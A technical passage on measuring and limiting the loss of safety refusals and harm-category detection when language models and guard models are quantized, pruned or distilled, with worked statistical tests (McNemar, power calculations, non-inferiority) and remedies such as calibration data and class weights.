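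Compression methods also differ in what they preserve. *UNICOMP* (Von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantization and distillation on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests. Its fairness score covers stereotypes, disparagement and biased preferences. The table gives each score as a percentage of the uncompressed model's, Llama first and then Qwen.

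| Method | Knowledge | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97 / 100 | 102 / 96 | 70 / 67 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 100 / 99 | 98 / 93 | 68 / 103 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 100 / 99 | 84 / 87 | 77 / 72 |
| Wanda, 50% pruned | 84 / 90 | 101 / 77 | 85 / 58 |
| SparseGPT, 50% pruned | 86 / 93 | 101 / 78 | 71 / 67 |

Quantized models kept nearly all their knowledge, but their fairness scores often fell by about a third. Pruning half the weights left Llama's safety score intact but reduced Qwen's by more than a fifth. Distilled models kept 84 to 86% of Llama's safety score and 72% of Qwen's. No method was reliably the best at preserving both scores on both models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

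Across 17 pairings of method and model, retained performance had a rank correlation of −0.04 with retained safety. With so few pairings, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. The result therefore makes a strong link unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

Von Rad and colleagues also conclude that compression harms other languages more than English. Their multilingual score is a poor test of this, because half of it comes from BBQ, which is in English. On the knowledge tests alone, the results for Llama are mixed. GPTQ kept all of the model's accuracy in English and 88% on a test that averages 14 languages, while one distilled version kept 99% in English and 76% across the 14 languages. Pruning with Wanda kept less in English (66%) than across the 14 languages (73%). Accuracy did not consistently fall more in languages with little training text,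 which is also true of Meta's 4-bit guard model.

### Inside quantized and pruned models

Heavy pruning changed image classifiers more unevenly than 8-bit quantization did, and researchers have looked for a similar contrast inside language models. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that strongly influences whether a chatbot refuses. They computed it as

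refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

They then measured the cosine similarity between the directions before and after compression, where 1 means the direction is unchanged. In two Llama models, the similarity was at least 0.99 after quantization but 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. They propose that this difference explains why quantized models tend to be safer than pruned ones.

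Their own results only partly fit this explanation. The refusal directions of two pruned versions of Llama 2 were about equally similar to the original's, at 0.35 and 0.34. Yet the first version complied with 17% of harmful requests and the second with 60%, compared with 16% for the original. Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every quantized model tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals, so a nearly unchanged refusal direction doesn't guarantee that a model will still refuse harmful requests.

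The measure is relevant to guard models because it compares harmful with harmless text, which these models have to tell apart. But Chhabra and Khalili averaged over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, so a loss on one rare or subtly worded kind of harm might not show up in the measure.

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, found a more complicated contrast between pruning and quantization in models that read images and text. Pruned models largely relied on the same components as the originals, but many of their internal features, which represent concepts, pointed in new directions. Quantized models differed more from the originals in which minor components they used, but the features they shared with the originals stayed better aligned. In one model, the average similarity of shared features was 0.73 after 4-bit quantization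 and 0.47 after pruning.

The researchers then tested refusals in a larger model, using 420 harmful inputs from 38 categories. They separated coherent refusals from garbled output.

| Version | Coherent refusals | Garbled output | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

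The half-pruned model gave the fewest harmful answers, but only because it so often produced nonsense. Xu and colleagues saw an extreme form of the same effect when a heavily pruned model's toxicity score fell almost to zero because its output was no longer language. Counting only harmful answers would make both models look safer. In the study of the half-pruned model, quantization damaged refusals less than pruning did, even though it saved more memory (about 75% compared with 50%).

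Elluru and colleagues also pruned only the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal. The model refused 32.5% of the harmful inputs, compared with 32.6% when they pruned random sets of the same size. This suggests that refusal depends on many parts of the model, so compression is unlikely to remove it by damaging a few of them. Detection of a rare harm could be more fragile, because models have far fewer training examples to learn it from.

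## How to test whether compression cost a category

An operator who has both a guard model and its compressed copy can directly measure how much detection was lost in a harm category, without training anything. The operator runs both models on the same labelled texts and counts the verdicts that changed. Most of the work is finding enough examples of rare harms and deciding beforehand how large a loss would matter.

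### The procedure

1. Name the harm categories, target groups and kinds of wording to test before looking at any results.
2. Set the largest acceptable loss of recall for each, based on how many more harmful messages it would let through in live traffic.
3. Collect labelled harmful texts for each category, along with harmless texts that resemble them.
4. Run the original model twice, to see how many verdicts change without any compression.
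5. Run the compressed copy on the same texts, with the same prompt, policy and threshold.
6. In each category, count the detections lost and gained, test the difference, and calculate how large the true loss could be.
7. Repeat the comparison with the thresholds set so that both versions wrongly flag the same share of harmless texts.

An operator has to make the choices in steps 1 and 2 before seeing the results, because afterward they can always find a category where detection fell. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test hypotheses stated in advance, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. If an operator planned to test self-harm and then notices a drop in privacy, the privacy result is a possible problem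 to check on new texts.

Operators should also publish the counts so that others can calculate both the absolute and relative loss. A fall in recall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of ten percentage points and means that the model misses a third more harmful texts.

Testing the original and compressed models on the same texts rules out many other explanations for a change within a category, such as differences in text length or difficulty. It doesn't explain why detection fell more in one category than in another. If most hate items in the test set use coded language and most self-harm items use explicit language, a larger drop on hate could be due to the wording.

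Step 4 matters because a model's answers can change even when its weights don't. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with the same command, and 1.3% of its scored answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software switched 2.4 to 2.8% of them, without a significant loss of accuracy. A guard model that gives its verdict in one token should vary less than a chatbot writing long answers, but the operator can easily check this.

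In step 5, the compressed copy should be the exact file that will go into production, running in the same software. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) shows that a study can fail to do this even when its analysis is planned in advance. The researchers diagnosed a model's weaknesses in a roughly 5-bit format and designed extra training to correct them, but they had to test the result at 16 bits because their tools could not produce the 5-bit files.

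### One hundred self-harm texts

Suppose a test set contains 100 texts about self-harm. The original guard model flags 70 of them and the compressed copy flags 60.

| | Copy flags | Copy passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Original passes | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Many people would compare the two recall figures as if they came from separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.067, where 0.65 is the average recall. The observed difference of 0.10 is 1.48 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time (p ≈ 0.14).

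That calculation doesn't account for both versions having judged the same texts. The verdicts agree on 80 of them, so those texts provide no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 20. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 15 or more losses out of 20 would be 0.0207. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.041.

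Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the gain in precision. The variance of a difference between two scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and two versions of one model tend to find the same texts easy or hard, so the covariance is large. In the self-harm example, pairing reduces the standard error from 6.7 points to 4.4. The 95% interval for the loss runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points.

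Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap loses this precision. Here the intervals are 61 to 79% and 50 to 70%, which overlap even though the paired test finds a difference. In their study of distilled guard models, da Cruz Filho and colleagues declined to rank models whose intervals overlapped. This rule is cautious, but it could hide a loss that a paired test on the same prompts would detect.

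McNemar's test works for recall because each text counts as either caught or missed. An F1 score isn't an average over texts, so it needs another method, such as the paired bootstrap. The operator draws a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, calculates the F1 of the original and compressed models on it, and records the difference. Repeating this a thousand times shows how much the difference varies.

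Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks only for losses and would give p = 0.021 in the self-harm example. This is reasonable if the operator chose it beforehand. Their results also show that the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of damage. In one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, 8.7% of scored answers switched and accuracy did not fall. In another, 9.0% switched and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, a clear loss on a test of 25,282 questions (p = 0.00002).

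A category needs at least six changed verdicts before a two-sided test can be significant at the 5% level. With five, the p-value is 0.0625 even if all of them are losses.

### Twelve categories

If an operator tests 12 categories at the 5% level and compression has affected none of them, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to have changed, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each category needs a p-value of 0.0042 or lower. The self-harm loss misses this threshold under both calculations, with p-values of 0.041 and 0.14. Even if all the changed verdicts went in the same direction, it would take at least nine to meet the threshold.

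The correction is unnecessary if the operator named self-harm beforehand as the single category on which the decision would depend. It is meant to guard against choosing self-harm afterward because detection fell most in that category. Such corrections change conclusions in practice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not significant after correction.

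Kübler and colleagues propose several ways to combine tests, including a pooled test that adds up all the losses and gains. If each of the other 11 categories also has 20 changed verdicts, ten in each direction, the totals are 125 losses and 115 gains, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.28. A pooled test can therefore hide a loss in one category, as an average can.

Their max-drop test asks whether the worst category is worse than chance would produce. For each category it computes

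z = (share of changes that are losses − 0.5) / √(0.25 / number of changes),

and takes the largest value. For self-harm this is (0.75 − 0.5) / √(0.25 / 20) = 2.24. A computer then simulates coin tosses for all 12 categories many times and counts how often the largest z is at least that high. In this example it would be about 22% of the time, so the loss is still not significant.

The two tests can give different results on real models. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points of accuracy overall, and the pooled test detected no significant loss (p = 0.21), but the max-drop test flagged a loss on at least one of six benchmarks (p = 0.014). One such result among 13 compressed versions could be due to chance, but an operator who got this result would have good reason to retest that benchmark's subject on new questions.

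### How many texts a test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect a loss that really exists. With 100 self-harm texts and the rates above, it is roughly 60% for one category and 26% after the correction for 12. Miller gives a general formula for the number of items a comparison needs. A version for yes-or-no verdicts is

n = [z_α √f + z_β √(f − δ²)]² / δ²,

where δ is the true loss of recall and f the share of harmful texts whose verdict changes. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z_α is 1.96, and with the Bonferroni correction for 12 categories it is 2.87. With δ = 0.10 and f = 0.20, the uncorrected calculation is (1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.436)² / 0.01, or about 155 texts.

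| True loss of recall | Verdicts that change | Texts for one category | Texts per category, corrected for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 12% | 92 | 162 |
| 10 points | 20% | 155 | 272 |
| 5 points | 20% | 626 | 1,097 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many texts. A given loss is also harder to detect when more verdicts change, because gains and losses that cancel out add noise. Detecting the ten-point loss in one category would take 155 texts if both versions judged the same ones, but about 356 texts per version if they judged different ones.

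These figures assume that the texts are independent, but in safety tests they often aren't. A hundred self-harm texts might consist of 20 situations, each worded in five ways, and a model that misses one wording will probably miss others of the same situation. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related items as a group. On three public tests, this made the standard error between 1.1 and 3.05 times as large. If the standard error doubles, the test needs four times as many texts to be as precise. The bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole situations instead of single wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions.

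Random sampling is impractical for harms that are rare in live traffic. If one message in 10,000 is about self-harm, an operator would have to label about 2.7 million messages to find 272 about self-harm.

### Ways round the shortage

**Labelling only the disagreements.** McNemar's test uses only texts on which the two versions' verdicts differ, so the operator can run both on unlabelled traffic and have people label only the disagreements. The 2.7 million messages would contain 272 about self-harm, and at the rates in the example, the compressed copy would lose about 41 detections and gain 14. If the versions disagreed on 1% of all messages, annotators would have to read 27,000 texts. They would read far fewer if the operator kept only texts that just one version had assigned to self-harm.

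The audit measures the net number of extra misses per million messages. It can't measure recall, because the operator never learns how many harmful messages both versions missed. If neither version detects a coded phrase, for example, the audit won't reveal it. The method reduces labeling but not computing, since both versions still have to process all 2.7 million messages.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a similar audit for image classifiers, in which people review the pictures on which compressed and uncompressed networks disagree most. It requires no labels for sex or age, so it can reveal affected groups that nobody thought to test. They used 30 networks of each kind. An operator usually has only one original and one compressed copy, so will see more disagreements that are due to chance.

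On the celebrity photographs, overall accuracy was almost 95%, but the uncompressed networks were right on only about half of the pictures whose majority label changed with compression. When two verdicts on a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is correct, so we would expect roughly half if compression corrected as many labels as it made wrong.

Disagreement is also a weak guide to a model's errors in general. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) ran 8-bit and lower-precision copies of a small Qwen3 model on multiple-choice questions. They measured how well disagreement between the copies separated the 8-bit copy's wrong answers from its right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best disagreement measure scored 0.684, and the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty scored 0.682. With a badly damaged 3-bit copy, disagreement tended to be higher on questions the 8-bit copy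 got right, because the 3-bit copy answered almost at random and so differed most from confident answers. A disagreement audit is therefore suited to measuring what compression changed, but finding harms that the original already missed requires a different method.

**Targeted and synthetic test sets.** An operator can write self-harm messages, generate them with a language model, or borrow an existing benchmark. This is the quickest way to get 272 texts, but they may not resemble what users write. Generated texts are especially risky if they all state the harm openly, because the test set then has no subtle cases.

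The choice of test set can change the result. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 100% of the harmful texts from one source and 55% of those from another. In the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter teacher had a higher macro-F1 than the DistilBERT student on standard prompts but a lower one on adversarial prompts (0.588 against 0.618). An operator who tested only one kind of prompt would misjudge what the smaller model had lost.

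**Functional tests.** A functional test checks one ability at a time with short, controlled examples. HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech detection, contrasts hateful statements with similar-looking harmless ones, such as a sentence that quotes a slur to condemn it. A functional test can show that a compressed model has started to fail only on implied threats, which a single score for all threats cannot show.

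XSTest similarly tests for overblocking. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, describes it as 250 safe prompts containing words often associated with unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe prompts. These cover ten types, with about 45 prompts each, which is too few to detect anything but a large change. Many functional suites also fill templates with different group names, so their items are related and provide less information than the same number of independent items would. A model that passes such a test can handle a simple case but may still fail on a long, ambiguous message.

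In **stratified sampling**, the operator ranks messages with a separate scorer, such as another guard model or a keyword search, and labels a larger share of the high-ranking ones. Suppose a million messages include 100 about self-harm, and the top-ranked 10,000 contain 80 of them. Labelling those 10,000 would find 80 cases, while labelling 10,000 random messages would find about one.

To estimate recall for all traffic, the operator also has to sample the other 990,000 messages and give each sampled message more weight. A 1% sample has an 18% chance of including any of the 20 remaining cases. Any case it does include counts as 100, so the estimate can vary widely. Those 20 are also likely to be subtle cases that the guard models miss. Using the tested guard model as the scorer makes this worse, because the sample then consists mainly of harms it already catches.

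The operator can instead concentrate on texts near the threshold, where rounding changes the most verdicts. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) confirms this pattern for a small image classifier. Kübler and colleagues located such items by asking the original model each of 12,032 questions ten times, with some randomness in its answers. They dropped the questions whose results never varied, which were nearly half of the total. The remaining questions included 86% of those whose results changed under 4-bit quantization. This approach works less well for pruned models or faulty conversions, which can also change confident verdicts.

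**Partial pooling.** An estimate for one small category can borrow information from the others. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, compared several such methods on hospital data. In their samples of 5,000 patients, nearly half of the 32 groups formed by race, age and sex had fewer than 25 people. One of the simpler methods, empirical Bayes, pulls each group's result towards the average:

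estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (observed − average),

where σ is the standard error of the group's own result and τ measures how much the groups really differ. Suppose recall fell by one point in the average category and by ten points on self-harm, with σ = 4.4 points. If τ is 3 points, the weight is 9 / (9 + 19) = 0.32 and the estimated loss on self-harm is 1 + 0.32 × 9 = 3.9 points. If τ is 6 points, the estimate is 6.9.

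Methods of this kind were much more accurate than separate estimates for groups of 25 or fewer. Herlihy and colleagues recommend a more elaborate method that also uses characteristics the groups share. For a guard model, these could be the target group, the language and whether the harm is implied, so that data on coded threats also informs the estimate for coded insults, and vice versa.

Partial pooling reduces error on average by treating outliers as probably due to chance. That is a serious drawback when the operator is looking for the one category that compression damaged more than the rest. The pooled estimate is a sensible best guess for a category with 20 texts, but it shouldn't replace the raw counts, and a low pooled estimate is no reason to skip collecting more texts.

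### A worse ranking or a shifted threshold

A new threshold can restore recall if compression lowered all the scores, but not if it made the model worse at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. The operator can tell which happened by comparing the recall of the original and compressed models at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose the original model wrongly flags 5% of harmless texts at a threshold of 0.5, and the compressed copy wrongly flags 3%. The operator lowers the copy's threshold until it also flags 5% of harmless texts. The last two rows of the table show alternative results.

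| Version | Threshold | False-positive rate | Self-harm recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 5% | 70% |
| Copy, same threshold | 0.50 | 3% | 60% |
| Copy, new threshold, scores had shifted | 0.42 | 5% | 69% |
| Copy, new threshold, ranking had worsened | 0.42 | 5% | 62% |

If self-harm recall returns to 69%, the copy is nearly as good as the original and only needs the new threshold. If it stays at 62%, the copy has lost some of its ability to recognize self-harm. Recall for one category can also stay low while others recover, because compression may have lowered that category's scores more than the rest. Testers can set a separate threshold for each category only if the guard model scores each one separately, rather than giving a single score for "unsafe".

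*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores each case by the probability of the guard model's verdict token and compares models' recall when each may flag at most 10% of harmless cases. On one of its two tracks, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard had similar AUCs, 0.913 and 0.897, but their recall at that limit was 83% and 69%. AUC covers every false-positive rate, including many that no operator would accept, so it can miss a difference at the rate an operator would use.

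The matched rate should therefore be close to the one used in production. A 10% rate would block 100,000 of every million harmless messages. Measuring a low rate requires many harmless texts. With the 600 that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, a rate of 0.1% would produce less than one false flag on average. Even their teacher's rate of 4.8% has a 95% interval of 3.2% to 6.5%.

The operator should choose the new threshold on one set of harmless texts and measure the false positive rate on another, because a threshold fitted to a sample performs better on that sample than on other texts. On the misuse benchmark's other track, thresholds set for a 10% false positive rate produced about 11% on average across 500 random splits of the data.

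### Wrong labels and chance variation

Wrong labels matter most among the texts whose verdicts changed, because people would often disagree about texts near the threshold too. Suppose annotators recheck the 20 changed verdicts in the self-harm example and decide that four of the 15 lost texts and one of the five gained were harmless. With 11 losses and 4 gains left, the p-value rises from 0.041 to 0.12, so correcting five of the 100 labels is enough to make the result non-significant.

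The annotators should not know which version flagged a text. They should also recheck some texts on which the versions agreed, because correcting labels only where the versions disagreed would make the two look more alike than they are.

Labels that depend on a cut-off create a similar problem. Most labels in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues come from an automatic toxicity score. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increases Qwen3Guard's measured recall from 84% to 92% and lowers its precision from 69% to 34%, without changing any of the model's verdicts. Researchers who use such labels should check whether the apparent effect of compression still appears at a different cut-off.

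A consistent labelling error may not cancel out when models are compared. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues converted several benchmarks' categories into their own seven without checking the result against human judgment, and argue that any error would affect all models alike. But the effect might differ if one model made the same mistake. An AI judge that labels the texts could introduce the same bias by favouring a guard model built from the same base model as the judge. Barocas and colleagues consider a disaggregated evaluation meaningless when the labels are wrong and nobody can tell how or how often.

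How many compressed copies to test depends on the method. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gives the same copy every time, so one is enough. Methods that use calibration data can give a different copy for each calibration sample, and pruning with retraining or distillation adds the randomness of training. With these methods, several copies are needed to tell whether a loss comes from the method or from one unlucky run.

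*Input-Layer Starvation* counts a class as damaged only if recall drops clearly in at least three of five pruned networks, a rule that other tests could follow. Biswas pruned each network from its own separately trained original, so agreement between them did not come from a shared starting point. Testing extra copies on the same 100 texts reduces uncertainty about the method, but reducing uncertainty about the category requires more texts.

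Guard models that write out their reasoning before the verdict may reach different verdicts on the same text, which adds another source of noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several verdicts per text can make a test much more sensitive. Averaging helps little with a guard model that returns a score directly, because its score varies little between runs.

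### "No significant difference" and "no important loss"

Developers often defend a compressed model by reporting that it did not differ significantly from the original. A small test makes that result easy to get. Suppose the compressed copy loses eight of 100 self-harm texts and gains four. McNemar's test gives p = 0.39, nowhere near significance. But the largest loss compatible with the data is

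observed loss + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

where b is the number of detections lost and c the number gained. Here that is 4 + 5.7 = 9.7 points, so the copy could be missing almost a tenth more of all self-harm texts.

A test of "no important loss" reverses the burden of proof, so the operator approves the copy only if this upper limit is below the acceptable loss set in step 2. With an acceptable loss of five points, the copy above fails, as does the copy in the main example, whose upper limit is 17 points.

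Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, or an equivalence test if it also rules out large improvements. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* uses an equivalence test with a stated margin to check that extra training in one subject did not change a model's performance in others. Such tests don't seem to be routine in compression research yet. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits how compression papers claim equivalence and what evidence they offer. Its examples of good practice include the model cards for Qwen's quantized models, along with papers that report the change in accuracy without calling the versions equivalent.

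Ruling out an important loss takes more texts than the earlier table suggests. If compression causes no loss in detection but still changes 20% of verdicts, an operator needs about 495 texts for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss in one category. If it changes 10% of verdicts, 248 are enough.

If a compressed copy must pass the test in all 12 categories, no Bonferroni correction is needed, because a copy with an important loss in any category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But with 495 texts per category and independent results, a copy with no loss in any category would pass all 12 tests only 7% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,100 texts per category.

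The main test set of da Cruz Filho and colleagues has 100 self-harm prompts. If a compressed copy changed 20 of the verdicts and gained as many detections as it lost, its true loss in detection rate could still be as large as seven percentage points. An operator with a test set of that size who cannot accept such a loss has to collect more texts or keep the original model for that category.

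## Ways to compress without losing rare categories

If a compressed guard model gets worse at detecting one category of harm, its operator can often change how the model is compressed instead of returning to the full-size model. The remedies below address different causes of this loss. Researchers have measured the effects of only two of them on guard models: giving rare categories extra weight during distillation, and passing difficult texts to a larger model.

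| Remedy | Cause of loss it addresses | Models tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration data with more rare cases | Importance averaged over typical texts | Speech recognizers, topic classifiers, language models | A sample of chosen texts |
| Quantization-aware training | Rounding noise | Toxicity classifiers | Training data and computing time |
| Group-aware pruning | Steep loss for some groups | Image classifiers, chat models | Group labels or paired sentences |
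| Protected layers | One fragile layer | Intrusion detectors, a classifier similar to a guard model | Slightly more memory |
| Class weights in distillation | Scarce categories in the training loss | **Guard models** | More false alarms |
| New thresholds for each category | Shifted scores | Image classifiers | Labelled texts, more false alarms |
| Routing to a larger model | Errors on difficult texts | **Guard models** | Memory and time for a second model |

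### Calibration data with more rare cases

Many compression methods average over calibration data, so pruning can remove a neuron that responds only to a rare harm. Developers can make this less likely by adding texts from rare categories to the calibration data. For example, raising the share of self-harm texts from 0.05% to 5% makes the importance score of a neuron that responds only to those texts 100 times as high.

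Developers can also leave the sample alone and reweight it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TARQ*, did this for speech recognition, where 4-bit rounding damages rare words more than common ones. Words that occur less than once per million made up about 7% of their calibration data, so standard methods minimize

0.93 × (rounding error on common words) + 0.07 × (rounding error on rare words).

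Wang and colleagues multiplied the rare-word part by a factor that makes both groups count equally in every layer. If a layer's inputs are equally large for both groups, this factor is 0.93 / 0.07, or about 13.

On Whisper-base, a small speech recognizer, reweighting lowered the error rate on rare words to 44.6%, from 47.6% with the standard 4-bit method, GPTQ. The overall error rate also fell slightly, from 9.5% to 9.3%. Larger models gained less. On two tests full of names and technical terms, the complete method, which adds a second correction, undid between 3% and 44% of the increase in rare-word errors that GPTQ had caused. It needs no labels or training, and the compressed model is no larger or slower.

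Evidence from text classifiers is weaker. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (Rahaman, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared random calibration samples with samples containing equal numbers of texts from each class. Balancing hardly helped classifiers that predict the class directly, as guard models do. It did help classifiers that pick the class under which the text would be most probable. At 3 bits, these lost less than 4% accuracy with balanced samples and more than 7% with random ones. This gain is puzzling because both datasets have equal class sizes, so a large random sample should already be nearly balanced.

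Favouring one kind of text during calibration can harm performance on others. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), a language model with 60% of its weights removed scored 52.2 on mathematics when calibrated on mathematical texts and 14.5 when calibrated on web text, but web text better preserved general abilities. A balanced mix outperformed web text at every sparsity. Developers of guard models should therefore include every harm category in the calibration data, along with harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

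### Quantization-aware training

Quantization-aware training gave 8-bit toxicity classifiers much higher worst-group accuracy on CivilComments than post-training rounding did, because it lets the weights adapt to rounding noise. Fedorov and colleagues used the method for their 4-bit guard model, but their results combine its effect with those of pruning and distillation.

Rahaman and colleagues point out that this training needs full access to labelled training data and often takes more computing time. Operators who download a guard model often don't have its training data. They can use their own labelled texts instead, but they will then need to give scarce categories extra weight, because the additional training may otherwise weaken detection of them.

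### Pruning objectives for groups

Tran and colleagues proposed a remedy for groups whose loss rises steeply under pruning. They train the network to

minimize J(all examples), subject to J(group a) = J(all examples) for every group a,

where J is the average loss. Groups with similar losses tend to have similar gradients and curvature, so pruning should affect them more equally. Developers can apply the constraint before pruning, during retraining afterward, or both. They need to know which group each training example belongs to.

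In one test on photographs of faces, Tran and colleagues removed 90% of a small network's weights. Applying an equality constraint after pruning narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst age groups from 13.4 points to 5.0, but overall accuracy fell from 55.9% to 47.2%. The best group therefore lost at least 3.7 points, while the worst gained at most 4.7 and may have lost accuracy too. With 70% of the weights removed, the gap widened slightly, from 15.2 points to 16.3. On larger networks, the researchers found smaller gaps with little or no extra loss of accuracy. But a network can satisfy an equality constraint by getting worse at the easier groups, so a minimum recall in each category would be a safer target for a guard model.

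Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, changed the pruning step itself. They started from SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, and calibrated it on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as the same stereotype about women and about men. For each layer, their method minimizes

½‖ΔW X₀‖² + ½‖ΔW X₁‖² + ‖ΔW (X₀ − X₁)‖²,

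where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights and X₀ and X₁ are its inputs for the two sentences. The last term preserves the difference between the layer's responses to the two sentences.

The table shows how often chat models correctly answered "not stated" to questions that invite a stereotype.

| Model and share of weights removed | Original | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one in four | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
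| Qwen 2.5 7B, one in four | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two in four | 73.2% | 28.5% | 24.9% |
| Same, with 256 general conversations added to the calibration data | 73.2% | 42.5% | 47.3% |

The pruned models run as fast as those from ordinary SparseGPT, and removing a quarter of the weights changed their general knowledge scores by less than a point. Under heavier pruning, broader calibration data helped more than the new objective. The Llama result is hard to interpret because the pruned model scored twice as high as the original, even though the method is meant to preserve the original's behaviour.

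In a guard model, the extra term would preserve any bias the original model had. Developers could instead pair coded threats with similar innocent remarks so that pruning preserves the distinction between them, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Protecting sensitive layers

The detector in *Input-Layer Starvation* collapsed because pruning removed most of its tiny first layer. Leaving that layer unpruned prevented nearly all the damage and required only 154 more weights, an increase of 2.6%. It also made the outcome more predictable, reducing the standard deviation of macro-F1 across five trained detectors from 0.164 to 0.012.

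Other changes helped less. Gradual pruning lowered macro-F1 by 0.165, compared with 0.271 for pruning in one step. When the first layer was twice as wide, macro-F1 still fell by 0.191. Each filter has three weights, so if pruning removes 80% of the layer's weights at random, a filter has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of keeping at least one, however many filters there are.

Biswas also repaired a collapsed detector by recomputing its stored averages from unlabelled training data. This reduced the share of harmless traffic it flagged to 33%, close to the original detector's 29%. Language models normally don't store these averages, so guard models would need a different repair.

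Protecting a sensitive layer by storing it at higher precision is more likely to work for rare categories. This prevented most of the changed decisions in Khan and Tiwari's classifier. If a model has 16 equal layers, storing one at 16 bits and the rest at 4 averages 4.75 bits per weight, which takes 19% more memory than storing every layer at 4 bits. A developer can find the sensitive layer by quantizing one layer at a time and counting the changed verdicts in each category.

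### Class weights in distillation

da Cruz Filho and colleagues gave the harmful examples in each category a weight of

w = √(negatives / positives), up to a maximum of 12,

where positives are the training texts in the category and negatives are all the others. With 1,300 self-harm texts among 75,000, the weight is √(73,700 / 1,300), or about 7.5. Without the square root it would be 57, and a few mislabelled texts could strongly affect training. The next table applies the formula to categories of different sizes in a collection of 75,000 texts.

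| Texts in the category | Weight | Category's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 3.0 | 25% |
| 1,300 | 7.5 | 12% |
| 375 | 12 (14.1 without the maximum) | 6% |
| 75 | 12 (31.6 without the maximum) | 1% |

The maximum applies to categories that make up less than about 0.7% of the texts, so the rarest harms still have little influence on training.

The weight also works like a lower threshold. With w = 7.5, a student that fits its training data well will score a text above 0.5 once the probability of self-harm exceeds 1 / (1 + w), or about 12%. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained only one small network both with and without the weights. The weights greatly improved its detection of self-harm but raised the share of harmless prompts it flagged from 9.0% to 16.7%. A lower threshold on the unweighted network might have achieved part of that gain.

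*Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) proposes adjusting the class weights during training, rather than fixing them in advance, to minimize the loss of the worst-performing class. The method repeatedly measures each class's loss on validation data and shifts weight towards the classes with the highest losses. Its theoretical guarantee weakens as the validation set gets smaller, which is a problem for rare harms. In a guard model, the method might also concentrate on a badly defined category. For example, harmful advice, which even the 8-billion-parameter teacher of da Cruz Filho and colleagues mostly missed, could take up much of a student's limited capacity.

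### New thresholds for each category

If compression has lowered the scores in one category, a lower threshold for that category can restore recall without retraining. The student classifiers of da Cruz Filho and colleagues support a separate threshold for each category, but the researchers left them all at 0.5, so the benefit for guard models is unknown.

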